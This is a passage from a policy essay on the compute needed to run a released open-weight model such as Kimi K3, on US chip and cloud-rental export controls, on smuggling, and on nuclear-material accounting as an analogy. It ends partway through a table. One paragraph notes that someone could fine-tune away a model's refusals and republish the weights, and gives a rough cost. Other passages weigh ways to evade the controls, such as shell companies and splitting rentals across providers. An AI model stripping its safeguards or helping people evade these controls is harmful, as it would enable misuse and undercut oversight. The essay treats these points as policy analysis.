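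This requirement probably makes it easier to train a model for software attacks than for biological ones. A computer can check whether an attempt to break into a simulated network has worked, but the only sure way to test many biological procedures is to carry them out in a laboratory. A general model may therefore need fairly little further work to become dangerous for software attacks, but much more for biological ones.

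Many small models are less useful than either comparison suggests. K2-Horizon includes a model of about 0.9 billion weights for phones. Anyone who wanted the abilities of the related 375-billion-weight model would do better to start from that model than to keep training the small one. Both are open-weight and fully trained, but only the larger one saves the downloader much of the work.

Nothing in AI corresponds to "weapons grade", and the term is imprecise even for uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security, in *Entering Dangerous, Uncharted Waters*, calls it a common fallacy that Iran would need uranium enriched to 90 per cent for a bomb. Holdren says that using the same mass of 60 per cent uranium in a simple design meant for 93 per cent would cut the explosive yield to about a quarter. A bomb becomes theoretically possible at around 20 per cent, but would require an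 impractically large mass of uranium.

Uranium enrichment can be measured on a single scale, but a model's abilities don't all improve together. The largest K2-Horizon model beat four other open models on a test of using software tools, while its main weakness was expert-level scientific reasoning. Testers interested in automated office work and those interested in advanced biology could reasonably disagree about how much of the work is already done in the same model.

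Even a single ability doesn't have a fixed level. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that agents can solve harder tasks when testers allow more computation per attempt. A model may fail a task with little computation and succeed with more, although its weights have not changed. By contrast, an inspector measuring uranium does not get a higher reading by running the instrument for longer.

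Thresholds for training compute can miss capable open models as well as closed ones. The largest K2-Horizon model took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train by the rule of thumb, not counting reinforcement learning. That is a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, yet the model came close to GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, on the test of tool use.

### Using a model and building its successor

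People with a model's open weights "can use it but not improve upon it", Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten. In 2016, he and others expected AI to consist of clever algorithms that anyone could pick up and develop. They objected to OpenAI's plan to publish its work because, if they had been right, anyone with the published model could have become a leading AI developer.

That is a little too strong, since Cursor did improve on Kimi K2.5. But it needed several times the base model's compute to do so, and it is now training a significantly larger model from scratch with a partner, SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If the tenfold increase is measured against Composer 2.5, the compute that went into Kimi K2.5 would be about 1.5 per cent of the new model's. Starting from Kimi K2.5 would then save very little compute, and Cursor would have to accept a size and design that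 somebody else had chosen.

Developing a successor also costs far more than its final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, or roughly $500 million of about $5 billion. For two Chinese developers, over slightly later periods, they put the share at 22.6 per cent (MiniMax) and 12.3 per cent (Z.ai). The rest of the spending went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released.

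Denain and Wu looked for signs that the two Chinese companies had skipped some of those experiments by learning from the leaders. MiniMax devoted a larger share to final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. They call the evidence from three companies inconclusive.

A released model can help build its successor by writing some of the training data. About 10 trillion tokens of the data for K2-Horizon were synthetic, meaning software generated them. If a model with 104 billion active weights had written that much text, the writing alone would have taken about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly as many as training the largest K2-Horizon model. Someone who downloads a model avoids paying for its original training, but needs a large supply of chips to generate this much data with it.

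Some releases include much more than a finished model. The K2 Team published its training data, code and logs, along with 380 intermediate versions of its six models. These would spare another developer many failed experiments that the weights alone would not. The developer would still have to train the model. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 2,000 chips would need about five weeks to repeat K2-Horizon's training run of 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. At $1.50 to $3 an hour for each chip, that would cost roughly $2.5 million to $5 million. Many companies and most governments could afford this, but they would only have reproduced K2-Horizon. A successor to the best closed models would cost far more.

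## What hardware a released frontier model still needs

The number of chips needed to run a released model depends on the model's size and on how much text the user wants it to produce. Kimi K3 is a good example. When Moonshot AI published its weights on 27 July 2026, only two closed models were clearly ahead of it in the company's own comparison. Within days, several groups had described in detail how they ran it.

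### Fitting the model into memory

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card published with the weights, lists a storage format of four bits (half a byte) per weight, which comes to 1.4 terabytes for 2.8 trillion weights. The actual file is about 1.56 terabytes. It is larger because, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, each group of 32 weights also needs a scaling factor and Moonshot left some parts of the model uncompressed, including the layers that relate each word to earlier ones.

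A portable drive can hold this file, but the model can't run quickly from a drive. A chip has to fetch each weight from memory before using it in a multiplication, so AI chips have fast memory right beside the processor. K3 uses only 16 of its 896 experts for any one token, but all 896 have to be in this memory because the next token may need a different 16, and nobody knows in advance which. K3 therefore does only as much arithmetic per token as a 104-billion-weight model, but it needs enough memory for all 2.8 trillion of its weights.

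K3 fits on one standard server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Each chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so the server has 2,304, about 740 more than K3 needs. A server with eight of the slightly older B200s has 1,536 gigabytes, which the cloud company Spheron calculates is about 25 too few, so the owner needs a second server. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, lists 16 B200s as the minimum.

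One copy of K3 needs 32 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Twenty-four would have enough memory for the weights, but the usual software splits every layer equally across the chips, and K3's layers don't divide evenly by 24. These numbers are in line with the few dozen chips that Sastry and colleagues expected one copy of a large model to need.

### From one user to many

Hardware that can hold K3 may still run it slowly. The cloud company Hyperstack measured 5.8 tokens a second for a single user on 32 H100s (*Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference*, 2026). A user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page reported 16.8 on 16 H200s. vLLM's developers got 118 on 16 of Nvidia's much newer GB300s, and 370 after adding a small model that predicts the next few tokens for K3 to check all at once.

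The H100 figure is closer to a minimum than to a typical speed. Those chips can't multiply four-bit numbers directly and have to convert them first. Hyperstack also connected its four servers by ordinary Ethernet and didn't use a helper model.

When a machine serves one user, its processors are idle much of the time while the chips fetch weights and exchange results. Serving several users at once uses some of that idle time. The 16 H200s produced about 147 tokens a second in total when handling 54 simultaneous requests, nearly nine times their output for one request, but each user got fewer than three tokens a second.

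Sharing works much better when many tokens are processed at once. If tokens went to experts at random, 54 tokens would together need about 62 per cent of the experts in a layer, and each expert the chips fetched would serve only about one and a half tokens. With 1,000 tokens, each would serve about 18. A large service can therefore get far more out of each chip than a small one. In its launch post, also called *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators (AI chips) with fast connections between them. It recommends this for efficiency, so 64 is not the minimum needed to run K3.

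Each open session also uses memory, because the server stores intermediate results for everything the model has read so far. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), which describes another program for running models, gives a figure of about 27 kilobytes per token, plus a fixed amount per session. A coding agent that has read 142,000 tokens therefore uses nearly 4 gigabytes.

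That length comes from *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026), which replayed recorded coding sessions on eight B300s. Total output stopped rising when more than eight sessions ran at once, because the server ran out of space to store results and kept discarding ones it soon needed again.

Better software can raise that limit. On eight GB300s, LMSYS ran 48 agent sessions at once by dividing the stored results among the chips instead of copying them all to every chip, and by moving some to the server's ordinary memory. The owner of a machine may be able to serve several times as many users this way without buying another chip. The 48 sessions still shared only 541 tokens a second, or about 11 each.

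### Compression and slow memory

People without such a machine can shrink the model. *Kimi K3*, by Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, lists an 861-gigabyte version and one of about 594 gigabytes, which is 62 per cent smaller than the original. Compression rounds the weights to fewer possible values, so the model loses some of what it learned. Unsloth reports that the larger version's first choice of token matches the original's about 90 per cent of the time, and the smaller version's about 79 per cent. Many mismatches are harmless, since one synonym is often as good as another, but an agent that writes thousands of tokens has many chances to go wrong.

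In compressed form, K3 can run on a single desktop machine, such as Nvidia's DGX Station, or on a Mac Studio connected to a second device with 128 gigabytes of memory.

Another way to save on chips is to keep most of the experts in a server's ordinary memory, which is slower but much cheaper. A Hugging Face user ran two compressed versions on one server with eight H100s and two terabytes of ordinary memory, according to qtum's *Kimi-K3-GGUF*. Hyperstack used four times as many chips.

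A model can also run partly or wholly from disk, but slowly. Unsloth's *Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that a machine running that older, smaller Kimi model writes 5 to 10 tokens a second, but less than one when part of the model has to stay on disk. K3's 104 billion active weights come to at least 52 gigabytes per token, or about 20 after the heaviest compression. If all 20 gigabytes came from a disk that supplied 7 gigabytes a second, each token would take about three seconds and a 2,000-token answer more than an hour and a half.

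One person might tolerate that, but these methods help much less with serving many users. Compression frees some memory for their sessions, but the chips still do about as much arithmetic for every token, and every user gets a slightly worse model. Slow memory is a bigger handicap with many users than with one, because their tokens together use most of the experts, and the server has to fetch all of those experts over the slow connection.

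### Three users

The same file requires very different hardware depending on who has it. The estimates in the table use Hyperstack's price of $2 an hour for an H100 and assume $6 an hour for a GB300.

| User | Assumed use | Chips | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 20 answers of 2,000 tokens | 32 H100s for about three hours | About $180 |
| Criminal group | 48 agents for a week | 8 GB300s | About $8,000 |
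| State, chat service | 10 million people, 50,000 tokens a day each | About 6,600 GB300s | About $350 million a year |
| State, agent service | 10 million people, one long agent session a day each | About 125,000 GB300s | About $6.6 billion a year |

The single person pays about $55 of the $180 before asking anything, mostly for the half-hour in which four servers download the file. Using a company that already runs K3 is far cheaper. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output, so the 20 answers would cost 60 cents. Chip controls have almost no effect on this person. A company that hosts the model can refuse a question or close an account, but a company that only rents out the chips doesn't normally see the questions.

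For the criminal group, the table uses the speed LMSYS measured with 48 agents, which gives about 330 million output tokens in a week. The group could also pay a hosting company by the token. In the sessions Chen and colleagues recorded, an agent typically took 65 turns, and in each turn it read 142,000 tokens and wrote 444. Most of the reading repeats earlier turns, and Moonshot charges a tenth of the normal input price for text its servers still have stored. If that discount applied to nine-tenths of the tokens read, a session would cost just under $6.

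Controls on chip exports would probably miss this group, because eight chips fit in one server. The server would be expensive to buy, since AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, but the group can rent one. If rules on renting chips required the cloud company to check what its customer was doing, it would have a week to notice. A government's hacking unit could do the same work with the same eight chips, and its state would have little need to rent them.

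Only the state that wants to serve millions of people needs a large number of chips. The estimate for its chat service assumes that each chip handles 2,633 tokens a second, the best rate LMSYS measured for input and output tokens combined. At that rate, ten million people using 50,000 tokens a day each would keep about 2,200 chips busy on average, and the table allows three times as many for the busiest hours. A real service would probably need more, because generating an output token takes more chip time than processing an input token.

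Replacing the chats with one long agent session per person raises the number of chips needed about nineteenfold, even if stored results cover nine-tenths of the input. Export controls can make a difference at this scale, because a state that could get only 10,000 of the 125,000 chips would have to offer agents to fewer people, limit each person's use or run a smaller model.

But such a state might not depend on American chips. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, the guide to the program LMSYS describes, includes a set-up with 32 Huawei Ascend A3 cards. A Chinese service could therefore run K3 without Nvidia, limited by the number and speed of the cards Huawei could make.

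Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers are already short of chips for inference. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions around the time of K3's launch because it lacked compute, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. But this was one company during a sudden rush of customers, and Epoch AI says demand for AI chips exceeds supply in general, so the pause doesn't show how much of the shortage was due to export controls.

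Publishing the weights also let other companies serve the customers Moonshot had to turn away. LMSYS thanks Google Cloud and six other companies for offering K3 on its software. A shortage of chips in China may hold back Moonshot's own business, but it does little to limit use of the model elsewhere.

### Frontier performance on a gaming card

K3 is far too big for a gaming card, even after compression. But a later, much smaller model may be able to do the same work, and for someone who wants a particular ability, that matters more than whether K3 fits.

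Epoch AI measured how long this takes by comparing the best open models that run on one consumer chip with the best models of any kind. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. According to a copy of the original finding on Longterm Wiki, anyone with Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months before. These models had at most 40 billion weights, about a seventieth as many as K3. Epoch compared models using two tests of knowledge and reasoning, an index that combines several tests, and a ranking based on users' votes.

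If that lag still holds, a model that runs on one gaming card should match K3's scores on such tests by about the middle of 2027. But the measurement dates from 2025, and Epoch warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer. The four measures also give little indication of how well a model can work on its own for days. A small model might match K3 at answering science questions well before it does at running a long software project.

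Prices have also fallen. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, an agent session that costs $6 today would cost around a dollar in a year for the same quality of work. The study also notes that much of the progress on advanced tests has come from using more expensive models, so the price of the best available performance has not fallen in the same way.

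A government that relies on the size of today's models to prevent people from using a given capability should therefore expect that protection to weaken within a year or two.

### Long reasoning and teams of agents

Chips have become more valuable after a model's release because developers now train models to use more computation on each task. K3 always reasons before it answers, and users can only choose how much. When Hyperstack gave it the same word problem at low and high effort, the reasoning grew from 54 tokens to 184 and the wait from 34 seconds to 57, but both answers were correct. The extra effort was unnecessary for such an easy problem, but on hard ones it can make the difference between failure and success, as AISI found when it gave agents more computation per attempt.

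Teams of agents are another way to use more chips. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a system in which the model splits a complex task into parts and gives them to copies of itself that work at the same time. This produced results up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Someone with only enough capacity for one agent would have to run the parts one after another and lose most of that advantage.

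On a long job, two people with the same weights can get very different amounts of work out of them, depending on their hardware. Moonshot had K3 design a small computer chip in a single 48-hour run. If K3 wrote continuously for 48 hours at the 118 tokens a second that vLLM measured, it would produce about 20 million tokens. Hyperstack's 32 H100s would take almost six weeks to write as much for one user, and would cost more than $60,000. The real run probably involved much less writing, because an agent has to wait while its tools work.

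Hardware matters little for some harms, because the dangerous part is a short answer. In the discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, one commenter accepts that the tasks models do today cost so little that the amount of inference wouldn't really matter if those tasks were catastrophically risky. Someone who asked K3 ten questions a day about a laboratory procedure for six months, and got a 2,000-token reply each time, would pay about $54. A shortage of chips would not stop that person, though a lack of materials, equipment or practical skill still might.

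The person might prefer a version of K3 that no longer refuses dangerous requests, and making one takes more hardware than running it. LMSYS fine-tuned K3 on 64 GB300s for 12 hours, which raised its score in a mathematics contest from 13 to 23 out of 30 problems. At $6 an hour per chip, that run would cost about $4,600. Training away the refusals might take much less time, but it would still require enough chips to hold the model and adjust it. Once one group has done this and published the altered weights, everyone else needs only the hardware to run them.

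## How well chip and cloud controls hold

Chips, unlike model weights, can't be downloaded, so chip controls could still limit what people do with a released model. That depends on whether people can buy chips legally, smuggle them, or rent them in another country. The United States has changed its chip rules several times since 2022, and until November 2026 they largely did not restrict renting.

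### From the first controls to the reopening

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export licensing office, released the first broad controls on sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia soon designed versions for China that had slower connections but could still train large models. A year later the bureau closed that loophole by basing its limits mainly on how much arithmetic a chip can do.

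A chip's total processing performance, or TPP, is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, extended the controls to the whole world and to some model weights. It sorted countries into three tiers, with China and other countries under US arms embargoes in the bottom tier. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, each country in the middle tier would have had a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and could have doubled it by making certain commitments to the US government. The quotas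 would have made it harder to build large data centres for Chinese customers in countries such as Malaysia.

The quotas never took effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. The announcement also left doubt about whether exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' operations outside China. About a year later the Commerce Department said they did. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it was unclear how many chips exporters had shipped in the meantime, and that data centres could keep using the ones they had.

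The administration also reopened some sales to China itself. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing licence applications for H200-class chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Exporters must also show that the computing power they send will not exceed half of what they ship to US customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

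A Chinese company could meanwhile rent chips that it wasn't allowed to buy. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export, because nothing crossed the border, and it repeated this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that export controls therefore didn't stop a data centre from serving customers in countries that the chips couldn't be shipped to without a licence.

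### What the November 2026 rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Unusually, the bureau says that it did not write the rule, and it credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

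The rule regulates rental contracts indirectly, by controlling chip shipments. Sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world, whether by export, re-export or transfer, requires a licence if the sender knows that the data centre will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in certain places. These are Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s at the rate in Perkins Coie's figures. Fewer of the newest chips would reach the threshold because each has a higher TPP.

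Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes several provisions meant to prevent evasion. Data centres count together if they share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a unified whole. A chip remains covered after someone builds it into a foreign-made server. A data centre that bought its chips for European customers may also need a licence if it later gives a Chinese company access above the threshold.

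Data centres that already supply more than 12 million TPP to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to data centres that want to keep buying Nvidia's newest chips, but a much weaker one to owners who are content with the chips they have already installed.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but it would need one if it planned to rent more than 12 million TPP to a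 Chinese company. The bureau also threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

### Renting chips to run a downloaded model

The rule doesn't affect most people who download a model. It depends on where the customer has its headquarters, regardless of the model's origin. A French company or a criminal group in Europe can rent any number of chips to run the Chinese model Kimi K3.

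Even a Chinese start-up could run K3 abroad on a fairly large scale. One copy runs on 32 H100s, which total about 500,000 TPP, or 4 per cent of the threshold. The start-up could therefore rent enough chips for 23 copies at one data centre and stay below the threshold.

The threshold constrains training much more. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 760 of them would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and the model would be out of date by then. But they would need only about three months to match the computation that went into the largest K2-Horizon model. A Chinese company that stays just under the threshold could therefore train a respectable open model abroad, though not one of the most expensive frontier models.

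A company might be able to do more by using several data centres. Chips training one model together have to exchange results constantly, so a company that spread training over ten sites would have to connect them, and the sites would probably count as linked. Copies of a finished model don't need to communicate, so a company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers and run separate copies at every site. The bureau might still treat the sites as linked if the company balanced its users' requests between them, but each provider would have trouble discovering that the company was also renting from the other nine.

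A very large service is harder to divide up. The chat service in the earlier example, with ten million users, needed about 6,600 GB300s. Even if each counted as only one H100, the total would be nearly nine times the threshold. A Chinese company would need to find at least nine separate data centres and rent almost the maximum from each. In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security exempts only commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, so a chatbot service would count in the same way as a training run.

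The threshold makes sense for the bureau's stated purpose, which is to hinder companies in countries of concern from training advanced models. But it offers little protection against misuse of weights that are already public, because an attacker can do a lot with a few dozen chips and needn't work for a company in an embargoed country.

### What a cloud provider can know

Under US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and an exporter can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. The new rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including indirect ownership by people in the embargoed countries. The January rule on H200s similarly requires data centres in China to check their customers so that banned users don't gain remote access, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review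 Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). ArentFox Schiff adds that the licence applicant must list the intended cloud customers in certain countries.

Customer identity checks work best on established companies. A provider can ask for registration papers, identify the owners and compare their names with official lists. But a shell company in Singapore may have a local director, a local bank account and a plausible business plan. If the customer is a reseller, the provider sees only the reseller's name.

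Even basic facts about a chip buyer can be hard to establish. US officials suspect Megaspeed, which bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, of passing chips on to China. Stan calls it a Singapore company, but Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, calls it a Chinese one. Under the November rule, a data centre renting to such a customer would have to find out which description was right, or at least who ultimately owned the company.

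A cloud provider knows more about the amount of computing than about its purpose. It can see how many chips a customer rents, how long they run, how much power they use and how much data goes in and out. A download of more than a terabyte from Hugging Face, followed by steady use of 32 chips, would suggest that the customer is running a large open model. But a hospital's use of the model would look much the same as a criminal group's. The detection software described by Ansari could help enforce a limit on training, but it doesn't reveal whether someone running a finished model means harm.

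Many customers would leave if a provider read what they typed into the model, but the provider can detect some attacks without doing so. A model breaking into other companies' networks has to send traffic to them, and the victims may complain to the provider. Asking a model about a laboratory procedure produces no such traffic. The provider may have records that help investigators later, but probably nothing that would have made it suspicious at the time.

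### How many chips get through

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Because successful smuggling is hidden, any estimate has to start from the cases that journalists and investigators have found and then allow for the ones they missed. The low end of the range would equip a few large training projects, while the high end would make smuggling one of China's main sources of AI chips.

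Prosecutions provide much firmer evidence, but cover far fewer chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or roughly 5,000 chips at around $30,000 each. Prosecutors said that workers in a related scheme replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. The number of prosecutions is a poor guide to the amount of smuggling, since it would rise if smuggling increased or if investigators got better at catching smugglers.

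The sums in the Megaspeed affair are much larger. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. A headline accompanying The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* refers to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. Seven billion dollars would buy about 200,000 chips, more than the median estimate of all chips smuggled in 2024, though the sales may have taken place over several years. The headline figure doesn't show how many of the sales were illegal.

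Chinese companies can also buy chips made in China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. His office ran the controls, so he had an interest in a low figure. For 2026, Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives an estimate for all Chinese factories equivalent to about 390,000 Nvidia H200s, adjusting for the slower speed of most Chinese chips. Introl, a data-centre contractor, takes the comparison from an analysis by CNAS, which compared that output with the 850,000 H200s that American companies might sell to China under the January rule.

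Those sales would roughly triple China's supply for the year and would be about six times the median estimate of what smugglers brought in during 2024. If the figures are approximately right, American licensing decisions could affect China's supply far more than smuggling does. But 850,000 is the number the rule might permit, and actual deliveries depend on which licences the bureau grants and whether China lets its companies buy the chips.

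Remote access is harder to estimate, because until November 2026 it was mostly legal and nobody had to report it. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. If each server held eight H100s, the company was using about 2,400 chips, three times the new threshold. The case shows that a company could train abroad on a useful scale, but not how many others did the same.

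The licence applications due by February 2027 should give the bureau its first systematic information about such arrangements, but they will not cover companies that evade the rule or stay under the limit.

### What happened to centrifuge controls

Nuclear suppliers have faced similar evasion for decades. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch company that was helping develop centrifuges for Urenco, a European enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and information about parts suppliers. Pakistan then bought much of what it needed from companies in Europe and elsewhere. These sales were often legal because export lists covered complete centrifuges better than they covered individual components.

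Khan and his associates later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They had parts made in several countries and moved them through trading companies, especially in Dubai. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted the BBC China, a ship carrying Malaysian-made centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. Information from the network's records and customers helped expose the rest of the network.

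The chip trade has some of the same weaknesses that A.Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network exploited, including middlemen, false paperwork and countries where goods can change hands without much scrutiny. In both cases, governments added items and destinations to their control lists after somebody had found a way around them. Khan's network operated for many years before governments broke it up, so a control that looks successful may have failures that nobody has discovered yet.

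The customers differed widely in their ability to use what they bought, though. Libya bought a great deal of equipment but lacked the engineers to make it work, and much of it was still in crates when inspectors arrived. Iran and North Korea had better-organised programmes and went on to enrich uranium. China's AI companies already employ people who know how to build and run a large cluster, so they can use smuggled chips almost immediately.

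R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist, sees a deeper problem with supply controls on centrifuges, which is that even developing countries may be able to build the machines themselves. He reached this conclusion in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) after reviewing the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. In the basic design, which dates from the 1950s, a thin metal tube spins in a vacuum on a needle bearing, and a magnet holds it steady at the top. A state that wants a few bombs can make thousands of simple centrifuges in ordinary workshops and accept that they are less efficient than the modern ones in commercial plants. Kemp therefore wants governments to pay more attention to why states seek weapons, because controlling the parts will not stop a determined state.

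His argument doesn't apply well to making AI chips. China has large companies, many engineers and a strong reason to replace Nvidia, yet CNAS expected China's 2026 output of AI chips to be less than half the number of H200s it might import. No workshop can make a substitute for ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and if centrifuges had been this hard to build, Khan's customers would have depended on him for every replacement.

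Kemp's point that crude machines can be good enough does apply to running a released model. K3 runs less efficiently on H100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, than on newer chips. A user who needs one copy can accept that, just as a state that needs one bomb can accept an inefficient centrifuge. Inefficient chips are much harder to accept for a company competing to train the world's best model.

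### Can a leaky control limit scale?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and better algorithms have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. It cites DeepSeek, which released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors despite the controls. It also accepts that the controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies, which is the main claim supporters of a leaky control need to make. A company short of chips can still produce a good model, but the shortage may limit how many customers it can serve, how many experiments it can run, or how quickly it can produce its next model.

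Prices would be one good test of how well the controls hold. If smugglers could bring in as many chips as anyone wanted, competition between them would push the price in China down towards the price elsewhere, plus the cost of transport and some payment for the risk. A price that stayed well above that level for years would mean the controls were keeping chips scarce. Rental prices would also be useful, because a Chinese company that can rent chips cheaply in Malaysia has less reason to pay a smuggler.

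Comparing Chinese developers with unrestricted companies elsewhere that have similar budgets would also help. If the Chinese companies regularly had fewer chips for the same money, made customers wait longer and trained smaller models, global scarcity would be a much less convincing explanation for shortages like Moonshot's. The quality of Chinese companies' best models is a worse measure, because they can partly make up for a lack of chips by distilling American models or finding better methods.

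The November rule should produce some useful evidence. If it works, data centres in Southeast Asia will apply for licences or lose large Chinese customers after February, and those customers won't find as much computing power elsewhere. If many Chinese companies rent just under 12 million TPP, the rule is affecting them, but they also know from it how much they can rent without a licence. If the same customers reappear under new names in unlisted countries, with just as many chips, the rule will mostly have moved the business to other countries.

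Chatham House recommends several layers of control, including limits on the computing power available for training, checks on cloud customers and restrictions on what people can ask a model to do. These layers would reinforce one another for a model that its developer keeps on its own servers. But someone who runs downloaded weights on rented chips can avoid the restrictions on requests, and the limit on training doesn't affect them if they don't train anything. Only the customer check remains, and for a rental of eight chips it may require little more than a name and a working credit card.

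## Whether copies of model weights can be accounted for like nuclear material

Chip and cloud controls do little to stop someone from running a downloaded model on eight rented chips. Governments might instead try to keep track of the models themselves, as the IAEA keeps track of uranium and plutonium. Its inspectors check each state's accounts often enough that a state diverting material would risk discovery before it could finish a bomb.

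### How inspectors balance nuclear accounts

A plant that handles nuclear material records what comes in and what goes out. From time to time the operator measures everything on site, and inspectors verify the result. The IAEA calls the difference between the records and the measurement "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel starts the year with 300 kilograms, adds 800 and ships out 760. It should then have 340 kilograms. The operator measures 334, so 6 kilograms are unaccounted for.

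The missing 6 kilograms of plutonium may not have been stolen. Much of the plutonium in a reprocessing plant is in liquids and powders, which nobody can measure exactly. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent (one standard deviation) when such a plant closes its balance. One per cent of the 800 kilograms that passed through is 8 kilograms, so measurement error alone could explain a gap of 6. But a theft would leave the same gap, and the IAEA accepts that its chance of detecting one is low at plants with very large stocks or poor measurements.

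Fuel assemblies are much easier to account for, because inspectors can count them. In an area that holds only countable items, the balance should be exactly zero, and if it isn't, somebody must look for a mistake or a loss.

Inspectors must be able to detect the loss of one significant quantity. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, the same as the measurement uncertainty in the example. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, three times the figure for highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for material that a bomb-maker would lose in processing.

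Inspectors also have to detect the loss soon enough. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA set a detection goal of one month for separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials inside spent fuel, and a year for material that needs further enrichment or conversion in a reactor. The goals could be longer in a state where the agency had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. They roughly match the time needed to make bomb components, except that a state could shape plutonium metal into components in seven to ten days, well before a monthly check.

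Inspectors rely on seals and cameras between visits. A simple seal may be a metal wire with a unique number and markings. A more elaborate one monitors a loop of optical fibre and logs every opening. If a seal is broken, inspectors measure the material again, because a broken seal doesn't prove that anything is missing.

### Listing the copies of a private model

A laboratory that keeps its weights private can list its copies more exactly than any plutonium plant can list its plutonium. Each copy can be counted, and a program can check its contents by computing a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters derived from the whole file. Identical files produce the same string, and changing a single weight produces a different one.

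*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts and recommends further steps laboratories should take to protect their weights. It defines five security levels, each by the attackers it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|
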